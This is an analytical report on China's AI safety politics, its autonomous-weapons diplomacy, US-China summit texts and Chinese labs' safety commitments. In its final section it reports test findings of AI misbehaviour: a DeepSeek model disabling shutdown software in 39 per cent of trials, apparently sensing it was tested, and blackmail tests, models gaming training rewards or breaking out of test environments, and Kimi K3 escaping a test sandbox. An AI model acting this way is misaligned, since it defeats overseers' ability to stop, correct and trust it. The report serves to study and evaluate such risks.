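Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, gave his starkest warning at a Chinese state event, the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai. He compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In Paris seven months later, he was much milder, praising the Chinese company DeepSeek for cutting the cost of large models and speaking generally of "risks and challenges", according to Tsinghua University's *China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The contrast counts against the idea that Chinese scientists save their alarm for foreigners, although foreigners also attend the Shanghai conference.

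By July 2026 Yao had become more specific, listing misuse, loss of control over long tasks and the erosion of human thinking as the main risks. He has also signed joint statements with Western scientists. The latest, from London in April, warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It treated loss of control as a further challenge, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). He co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* on an "irreversible loss of human control", and his team is developing automated tests for advanced models.

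Zeng has been the bluntest abroad. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and in April 2026 he told a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. He made much the same technical argument to Chinese readers in the Party's own newspaper, which originally published the interview that China Daily ran in English in February 2026. In the Chinese text, People's Daily (2026) quotes him as saying that training models on human feedback, the usual way of teaching them human values, probably won't work on superintelligence.

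He also adapted the argument to the newspaper by placing special responsibility on developed countries with advanced technology and recommending China's Global AI Governance Initiative to the world. In July 2026, he spoke about his research at a meeting of China's main scientific association in Beijing and sounded far less apocalyptic. His team had catalogued 176 kinds of harmful human behaviour and found fewer than 30 in current models, which he took to mean that many risks had yet to appear. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) reported the talk in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*.

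Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, talks more about institutions than about the technology. He has signed several of the scientists' joint statements abroad, and he told the Sanders panel that existing agreements on AI were "fragmented". He introduced CnAISDA in Paris as a way to carry out Xi's governance initiative. His research has a similar focus, and a 2024 paper of his treats AI safety as a global public good.

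Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua scientist who said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks, is sceptical about more distant dangers. According to logogram, in the same speech he dismissed the risk of people using AI to create weapons but called deepfake fraud a serious present danger. He called AI's flaws an immediate worry, not a long-term one. In his research he wants to fix them with a "third generation" of AI that combines learning from data with explicit knowledge. He also argues that an intelligent machine needs some freedom and can't obey people completely, which is hard to reconcile with the official demand that AI stay under human control.

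### Conviction or assignment

Warnings made before the leadership took a position are the best evidence of conviction. In 2015, two years before the State Council's AI plan, Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote about a self-improving machine "superbrain". He was hopeful, but admitted he didn't know "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI. logogram found parts of it confused, because it recommends a method for teaching machines human values, then says the method would be extremely difficult. The confusion at least suggests that nobody had told Huang and his colleagues what to write.

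Like Huang, Zeng signed the March 2023 call for a pause, and that May he signed a statement on extinction risk. Both signatures came months before Xi's governance initiative and are good evidence that Zeng was worried. Yao's remark about elimination also went well beyond official language at the time.

Xue is harder to judge because he helped write the official line. He chaired the committee behind the science ministry's 2021 call for human control. When he says the same today, he may be repeating Xi, or Xi may have adopted a view that Xue already held. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the association's most prominent spokeswoman, is also a mixed case. In her article announcing CnAISDA, she defended open-source AI, in which Chinese companies are strong. But in July 2025 she signed a statement in Shanghai warning that some systems could already undermine their creators' control.

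Even sincere concern may not change what an institution does. Huang has called for as much investment in managing risk as in development, but logogram found that the Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, had not produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen's laboratory in Shanghai has produced a good deal of it, including some of the best Chinese tests for dangerous abilities.

### How scientists reach policymakers

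Scientists' most direct route to China's leaders is a Politburo study session. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the members on AI in April 2025. Three months later he warned in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". TC260 used similar language about self-improvement in its third framework in 2026. But Zheng's Politburo briefing isn't public, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

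Scientists also sit on drafting groups and advisory bodies. Contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* included Zeng, staff from CAICT and Alibaba Cloud, and a Cambridge researcher. In some of these bodies, the state may influence the experts more than they influence it. Jiang and Cao write in *Wuzhen Summit* that an AI committee announced at Wuzhen in 2024, with Alibaba Cloud's founder as chief expert, was meant to promote China's perspective on governance.

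Zhou's influence is easier to trace. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. A year later Huo, the planning official, cited the law by name as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. Zhou coined the phrase, so Huo can hardly have arrived at it independently. This is firm evidence that Zhou influenced what an official said, but not that he influenced a rule. Xi's July 2026 line about improving safeguards more promptly as AI speeds up expresses a similar idea, but Xi could easily have reached it without Zhou.

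### Diplomacy or a voice at home

The association's timing and design support the view that all this is mainly diplomacy. It appeared three months after China missed out on membership of the institutes' network, made its debut in France and addressed an international audience in English. It does not supervise any developers. Singer and colleagues themselves think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low ranking only nine months after helping to launch the association, which called for early warning of existential risks.

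Beijing has treated safety talks as useful diplomacy before. A speaker on ChinaTalk who worked on the Biden administration's approach recalled that China first gave it "a cold shoulder", then agreed to discuss AI after seeing "little downside". McGuire goes further in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, arguing that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. Even Tsinghua University, which hosts the association, publishes doubts about whether such warnings lead to cooperation. An essay on its website describes the definition of AI risk as "a new arena for international competition".

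The opposing case is that the association gives people who were already worried more standing at home. If Beijing had wanted only a seat at foreign meetings, it could have sent diplomats with no record on extinction risk. Instead it supported a group that included Yao and Zeng, and both have continued to speak out. At the 2025 session, they appeared on one of the conference's main stages with a Shanghai vice mayor and a planning official. The head of CAICT warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials. Tsinghua also publicised the April 2026 London statement in Chinese, so the statement's warnings reached readers at home.

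Singer and colleagues proposed the 2025 conference as an early test of the association's influence in China, asking whether top leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The results favour the view that the association's role is mainly diplomatic. Premier Li Qiang's message was much the same as in 2024, and the new commitments were voluntary. Safety was more prominent than before, but the number of forums on AI safety and governance rose only from 15 to 16.

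Diplomacy probably explains most of the government's support for CnAISDA, but not the worries of the association's best-known scientists, since several of them voiced those worries before it existed. There is still no sign that the association has changed what a Chinese company must do before releasing a model.

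## Human control of weapons in UN statements and summit readouts

On 13 April 2018, at United Nations talks on conventional weapons in Geneva, China's delegation announced that it wanted a treaty "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel had all rejected a ban, so China appeared to be offering more than its main military rivals. But the scope of the ban would depend on which weapons China counted as fully autonomous.

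### What China offered to ban

China's delegation stressed that the ban would cover only the use of lethal autonomous weapons, so countries could still develop and build them (Kania 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

A few days earlier, China had submitted a position paper that defined lethal autonomous weapons by five conditions. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) listed the same five and proposed banning weapons that meet all of them.

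The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, shows how much this leaves out. After launch, it circles an area without an operator, searches for radar signals and dives into their source.

| Condition | China's definition | Does the Harpy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes during the entire task | Yes, once launched |
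| Impossible to stop | Nobody can end the operation after it starts | Probably |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims whatever the conditions or target | No, it attacks radars |
| Evolution | It teaches itself new abilities beyond what people expect | No |

China's ban would therefore allow a weapon that finds and destroys its target without human control. Because a land mine does not learn, the ban would not cover it either, even though it kills whoever steps on it and nobody can call it back.

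Few commanders would want a weapon that met all five conditions, since it might kill their own troops and they could not switch it off. China would therefore lose almost nothing by giving it up. It could have made the same offer whether or not it planned to build autonomous weapons, so the offer is weak evidence about its plans. Kania thought such a ban might be merely symbolic and might make the weapons it left out seem legitimate.

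A much broader definition was available from the Chinese military, whose 2011 dictionary described an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The dictionary was describing a type of weapon, not proposing to ban it, so the difference doesn't prove that the diplomats were acting in bad faith.

A forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, also calls the diplomats' definition "somewhat narrow". China may have considered the definition a starting point, since in the 2022 paper it encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

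The April 2018 paper also shows that comparing successive texts can mislead. In 2016 China had supported a legally binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons. The 2018 paper left out that support, but within days China's delegation called for a treaty. An analyst comparing only the two texts would reasonably have concluded that China was backing away from one.

### Acceptable weapons and the meaning of control

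In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into two groups, unacceptable and acceptable. It said countries should prohibit unacceptable weapons, which meet all five conditions. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but are "always under human control", meaning that people can use them reliably, suspend them at any time, and follow the laws of war, for example by distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate acceptable weapons.

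The Harpy seems to fall under neither the ban nor the acceptable category. It is too selective to fall under the ban, but it isn't acceptable if nobody can suspend it in flight. China did not explain what countries should do about weapons like this, which are the most likely to cause disagreement.

Its model for a treaty was the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but not developing them.

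The 2022 paper also helps to interpret Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, where he used almost the same phrase about AI in general. If he meant what China's diplomats had meant, "human control" would require a supervisor who can shut the system off, but nobody would have to approve each attack. Many foreign readers would probably take the phrase to require more.

China may be sincere about control in this weaker sense. Kania thought the Chinese military was unlikely to let machines fight unsupervised, because it insists on centralised command and hesitates to give even its officers much freedom. The military seemed less troubled by having a person supervise a weapon without directing it. On this view, the Party has reasons of its own, separate from its diplomacy at the United Nations, for wanting to be able to stop its weapons.

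### Votes, summits and military purchases

China has been cautious when asked to support texts that others wrote. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and China was one of 11 countries that abstained. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and did not ban anything. China probably preferred to keep the subject in the Geneva talks, where decisions require consensus and any participant can therefore block a treaty.

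It has also become less willing to sign the declarations from a series of international summits on military AI, none of which are binding.

| Summit | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Declined | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

The Seoul text was more specific than the first. For example, it called for human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. China's refusal in Seoul suggests that it did not want to go into such detail or follow rules drafted by American allies. Its refusal in Spain is weaker evidence about China in particular because the United States refused too.

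On 27 November 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control. According to Concordia AI, the white paper called for weapons to stay under human control and for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications" of AI. In it, the government also promised to avoid an AI arms race and called for countries to agree on rules by consensus. A central government white paper carries more authority than a diplomat's working paper, but these passages set no limit that an inspector could check.

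Purchases are harder to interpret than votes. In 2021 CSET examined 343 AI equipment contracts that Chinese military units and state arms companies had published in 2020. The military seemed most interested in intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. Target recognition is a step towards weapons that choose their own targets. But a contract rarely shows whether an operator must approve an attack, and secret purchases don't appear in public records.

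China's position at the UN rules out so few weapons that outsiders can't use China's conduct to check whether it is keeping its word. Even clear proof that China was buying autonomous weapons would not show a breach. The position covers only weapons that kill indiscriminately, so China could buy thousands of drones that can tell a tank from a bus without contradicting it.

### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

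China has a more definite understanding with the United States on nuclear weapons. When Xi and President Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes it in much the same terms eighteen months later, so at least one leading Chinese university still treated it as a joint position after Biden left office.

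The two leaders also called for countries to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", in the White House's words. China had used the same phrase in its 2022 working paper, so American officials had probably accepted Chinese wording, or at least wording that China already accepted. The phrase's appearance in both readouts therefore shows little change in China's position. The nuclear sentence is better evidence of change because it names a specific decision and a specific weapon.

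The Lima wording covers the decision to launch but not the information used to make it. An AI system could detect an apparent attack and recommend a response, and a president with only minutes to decide might simply follow it. The Seoul text, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier, also covered that information.

The sentence was also less prominent in Chinese policy a year later. Concordia AI found no mention of AI risks in the nuclear section of the 2025 white paper. This suggests that officials had not made the understanding a regular part of China's nuclear policy, though the omission doesn't cancel it.

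### Two summits on AI in 2026

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that the countries would start talking. He also told CNBC that they would set up a "protocol", which the ministry did not mention, to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

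China may not have shared that aim. On ChinaTalk, just before the visit, Matt Sheehan suggested that Chinese officials worry less than Americans do about foreign terrorists using AI. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official for China, disagreed, pointing out that the Party habitually plans for the worst. Later Chinese statements partly support Bessent. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, but he didn't specify whose misuse he meant.

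The Chinese and American versions of the September summit in Washington were the closest match of the year. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the Chinese version. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one, which comes from a White House fact sheet.

| Subject | Chinese list of outcomes | American fact sheet |
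|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Next exchange | "In November" | "By November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "AI-related incidents" | A communication channel for "SI incidents" |

The two versions follow the same order and use many of the same words, so officials almost certainly negotiated the text. The main difference is the term "SI" ("super intelligence"), which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House told reporters that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's list and its account of the leaders' next meeting both kept "AI", so China evidently had not adopted the new term in its own documents, whatever Xi said to Trump.

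The choice of term could matter if the channel is ever used. Trump seems to use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but there might be nothing to report for some time through a channel limited to superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the accounts of this meeting differed much more. Trump's account comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave his on CNBC the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's written account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

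| Subject | Trump | Bessent | China's written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | The leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" | They agreed on human involvement and other safeguards | No mention |
| Military AI | Not among his reported remarks | They agreed that humans must always be involved | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general | Not among his reported remarks | Discussed only in connection with the military | Xi called on both countries to ensure it |
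| Superintelligence | They discussed it without defining it | He used "SI" for AI | No mention |

Only Bessent described an agreement on military decisions. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries "should" ensure human control, and did not connect this with weapons. Elsewhere in the same text, Xinhua wrote that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xinhua therefore distinguished what Xi had proposed from what both leaders had accepted, and put AI among the proposals.

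Bessent also gave two versions of the agreement, one saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another saying that humans must be involved before the launch of any "major military operation". The second would allow AI to choose the target of a single drone strike, or to direct many strikes after a general had ordered the campaign. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

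Trump's remarks are hard to rely on. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the morning of the September summit he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same. But by the end of that visit, the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel, and Xi had called for human control, which is hard to square with leaving AI where it is. In November Trump spoke of guardrails, but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the same day that he rejected international rules.

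### What a matching sentence proves

When the same sentence appears in both accounts of a meeting, both governments have accepted it publicly, and neither can easily deny it later. The nuclear understanding and the September incident channel are therefore the firmest results of these meetings. But matching wording doesn't show that the governments mean the same thing by it or will act on it. The texts of the 2015 cyber pledge also matched, and China probably broke the pledge within three years.

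A claim that only one side makes may still be true. Xi may have told Trump that humans should make military decisions, and Chinese officials may have left this out because they didn't want to commit the armed forces in public. Bessent may equally have applied Xi's usual line about human control to weapons himself. China's text is equally likely in either case. It shows only that Beijing has not publicly accepted the commitment Bessent described, and foreign governments should not plan as if it had.

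The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If China's account of that meeting mentions human involvement in military decisions, Bessent's version will become much more credible. Another omission would make it only slightly less credible, because the leaders may not discuss the subject again.

### Whether vague words have opened working channels

Diplomats could reply that precise wording matters less than getting officials to talk. Governments that distrust each other can often agree only on vague wording, and their experts can fill in the details later. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes a similar case for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

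A general understanding between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in 2023 led to official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the nuclear sentence followed six months later. The timing is some evidence that the talks helped produce the sentence, but it doesn't prove it. The talks depended on the leaders' interest. They stopped after Trump took office in January 2025, and the second round never took place.

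The new dialogue has moved faster. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported in early September that officials were preparing talks on AI safety, with Bessent leading the American side. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange in documents later that month, which suggests that the talks took place. That next exchange was set for the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, but China's account of the meeting mentioned neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

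Much depends on who attends the talks. China's main AI regulators, including the CAC, had only a supporting role in the earlier talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing treated those talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, while Washington saw them more as a way to manage technological risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will create only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and act on what they find.

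Sheehan expected little from a hotline or a grand bargain. He thought specialists should instead compare, in fairly general terms, how they test models for severe dangers. Chinese laboratories do much less of this testing than American ones, so even limited exchanges could help. But learning how to test for a dangerous ability can also help a laboratory build it.

After the September summit, China announced a separate agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". For weapons, that agreement may matter more than the AI dialogue. If a drone fired on the other side's ship without orders, officers would need to reach each other within minutes to explain that nobody had meant to attack. The memorandum could help them do that even if their governments never agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

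## Company safety commitments and laboratory practice

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed six voluntary commitments on AI safety. Outsiders can check commitments like these more easily than an understanding between presidents, because the companies offer their models to the public and sometimes publish papers on how they built them. But most of the promised work happens inside laboratories, where each company decides what outsiders can see.

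### What the companies signed

China's AI Industry Alliance, which AI Frontiers describes as part of CAICT, organised the pledge. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure and be open about what their models can do. They also promised to advance research on frontier safety, including the safety of agents and robots. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the aim as industry self-regulation. Chinese law does not punish a company for breaking the pledge.

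"Safety testing" is broad enough here that a signatory could argue it was keeping its promise by running the content checks it already had to pass before launching a chatbot.

The Alliance released a revised version in July 2025, at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai. Concordia AI found the first five commitments unchanged. The research commitment is broader and now includes preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. But it no longer mentions agents or robots, and it doesn't define the frontier risks. A new seventh commitment is to take part in international discussions on safety.

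Five more companies signed the revised version: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, so readers learn little from the longer list about the laboratories that worry foreign governments most. CAICT had also begun collecting examples of how signatories were keeping their promises and published 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any one company did.

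Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had already signed a stricter pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Zhipu among them, alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies, including MiniMax, had joined by February 2025. There is no public evidence that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or ByteDance joined.

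The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they would assess severe risks and which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases, if they could not reduce the risk enough. AI Frontiers found that the Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones. This is true for teams, testing and openness, but none of the seven Chinese commitments, as Concordia AI summarises them, requires a company to hold back a dangerous model.

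### Five companies against the checklist

Together the two pledges suggest checking whether a company tests for severe dangers before release, has a team responsible for safety, publishes a risk framework, secures its models and data, and discloses its test results. The content checks that the CAC requires don't count as testing for severe dangers, since every company has to pass them. The same standard applies to all five companies, whichever pledge they signed.

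| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu | Moonshot | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No public evidence |
| Safety team | No public evidence | Done | No public evidence | No public evidence | Done in 2026 |
| Published framework | Not done | Not done | Not done | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Security | No public evidence | Partly | Partly | No public evidence | Partly |
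| Disclosure | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No public evidence |

"Not done" means reviewers looked for something that would be public if it existed and did not find it. "No public evidence" means only that neither the company nor outside reviewers appear to have described such work, which may still exist. "Partly" means a company has done something relevant but has not shown that it covers severe dangers or happens before each release.

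The missing frameworks are the clearest failure, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had none. Zhipu's omission is the most serious because the company had promised a framework at Seoul more than two years earlier, and signatories were supposed to share theirs before the Paris summit of February 2025. The institute did not grade Moonshot or ByteDance.

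DeepSeek has published the most detailed safety test results, but only after its R1 model was already in wide use. The tests, which mostly covered harmful answers, accompanied its September 2025 article on R1 in *Nature*, eight months after the model's release. DeepSeek judged R1's built-in safety to be moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found the model safer when a separate filter screened its answers.

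DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which a model earns credit during training by exploiting a flaw in the task. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for preventing this in agents. The work is relevant to loss of control, since TC260 had just described models that broke out of test environments to raise their scores. But a model that cheats is also a worse product, so DeepSeek would have reason to do this work even if it weren't worried about loss of control.

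Moonshot's 2025 technical report on its Kimi K2 model described attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported steps to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks, two months after Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a British test environment. The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Zhipu with building some safety research into its products. Zhipu has also released one model, GLM-5.3, in stages. None of these measures is a regular set of tests for severe dangers that a model must pass before release.

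ByteDance made the most visible staffing change. In August 2026 it reportedly set up a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Seed, its AI laboratory, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October Seed created its own department, Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Caixin reports that ByteDance wanted to make agents safer and guard against frontier risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. These risks are similar to those foreign laboratories test for and have little to do with political content.

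The new safety department at ByteDance's Seed lab is better evidence of concern than a signature on a pledge. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that the news came from an internal email obtained by the Chinese outlet The Paper, so the original audience was ByteDance's own staff. Salaries are also a continuing cost. But AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed was looking for only ten researchers, which is not many for a company of ByteDance's size, and nothing published so far indicates that the department can delay a release.

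According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, The Paper called the unit the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory. If so, the companies that promised safety teams in 2024 had gone almost two years without creating a comparable department. They may have kept the promise in a weaker sense. Alibaba, for example, divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team.

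DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot probably have some safety staff too. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), two organisers of a Chinese AI safety community estimate that each of the main Chinese companies has five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. The organisers have some inside knowledge because employees of the laboratories often take their courses. They are also seeking money and partners to help fill the gap they describe, which gives them a reason to stress how small the teams are.

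Security is the hardest item to judge because, as the Future of Life Institute found, companies everywhere rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models. The institute credited Zhipu with some ability to respond to incidents and to limit threats from models it uses internally. Alibaba has its security team, and ByteDance has the department it formed in August. The other two companies may have strong protection that they don't discuss.

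The American research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including all five in the table, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. Nine of those 31 had a result by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

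The count makes Chinese companies look somewhat worse than they deserve, because many of the releases came before the 2024 pledge and a minor model counts as much as a flagship. It also covered no American companies, so it can't show whether 3.6 per cent is unusually low. But a company that regularly disclosed its results at launch would have been easy to find, and the nine companies together did so only nine times.

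### What outside tests found

CAICT's tests of coding models are the most detailed official measurement of how these companies' products behave. According to ChinAI, CAICT assessed 15 open-source models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Testers had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain what code does. They checked the responses for ordinary faults and for help with malicious requests, such as writing malware.

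CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of their attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used more advanced tricks. They resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

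CAICT tested models that were already available, so either the developers had not run similar tests or they had seen similar results and released the models anyway. Neither possibility fits well with a promise of rigorous testing. But CAICT tested no foreign models, so its figures don't show whether Chinese models were worse than others. It also left most of the results anonymous, which spared the companies embarrassment.

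CAICT has conflicting roles. It belongs to the industry ministry, which wants Chinese AI companies to succeed. It also promotes the safety pledge, collects the evidence that companies are keeping it, and tests their models. Companies volunteer for its assessments and can earn certificates, so those expecting bad results may stay away. These interests would tend to make CAICT lenient, which makes its harsh findings on coding models more believable.

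CAICT's priorities have also been difficult to follow. Its safety benchmark began in April 2024 with tests of whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, but the update a year later covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* took this as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking, but ChinAI withdrew that conclusion after finding the coding tests. A Chinese institution's latest announcement may therefore not reflect all of its work.

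An outside Chinese group has looked more directly at loss of control. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 tests of agents running on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of trials when warned that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2 per cent when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, computing power or special access.

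The model did better than earlier V4 versions on several tests, including one for blackmail. DeepSeek may therefore have trained it against such behaviour without saying so, though the improvement could also be a side effect of other changes. The model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tracks four kinds of risk over time: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. It covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI runs the monitor itself, but it wrote a risk framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and holds a forum at the World AI Conference. It therefore has reason to stay on good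 terms with officials and companies.

In its first-quarter 2026 report, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the monitor at the Shanghai conference on 19 July. An August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Risk can jump that much because models have become more capable while their safeguards have stayed the same, even if developers haven't become more careless. A new version of a monitor may also measure risk differently. The split in the first-quarter results is more informative, since we would expect it if companies worked hardest on the harmful answers that regulators and customers notice. But the monitor also covers American developers, so the trend can't be blamed on Chinese companies alone.

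The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on their practices as well as their models. The institute is an American nonprofit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it starts from the view that the risks are severe. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. One of the experts was Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who has warned that superintelligence could not be kept safe. Scores in the table run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), and the December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

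| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment and on preparing for existential dangers. They did best on current harms, a category graded partly on how models perform in outside safety tests. Zhipu and Alibaba got a C- in that category, well above xAI's F. The small declines in their overall grades may mean little, because the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer since December. Those changes less easily explain why DeepSeek's score fell by more than half.

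The index can't easily tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it. The institute acknowledges this problem, which affects Chinese companies more than most. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute also stopped collecting evidence four months before ByteDance's new department and the latest DeepSeek tests. It did give reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge every company by American disclosure practices.

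### Why practice may differ from what companies publish

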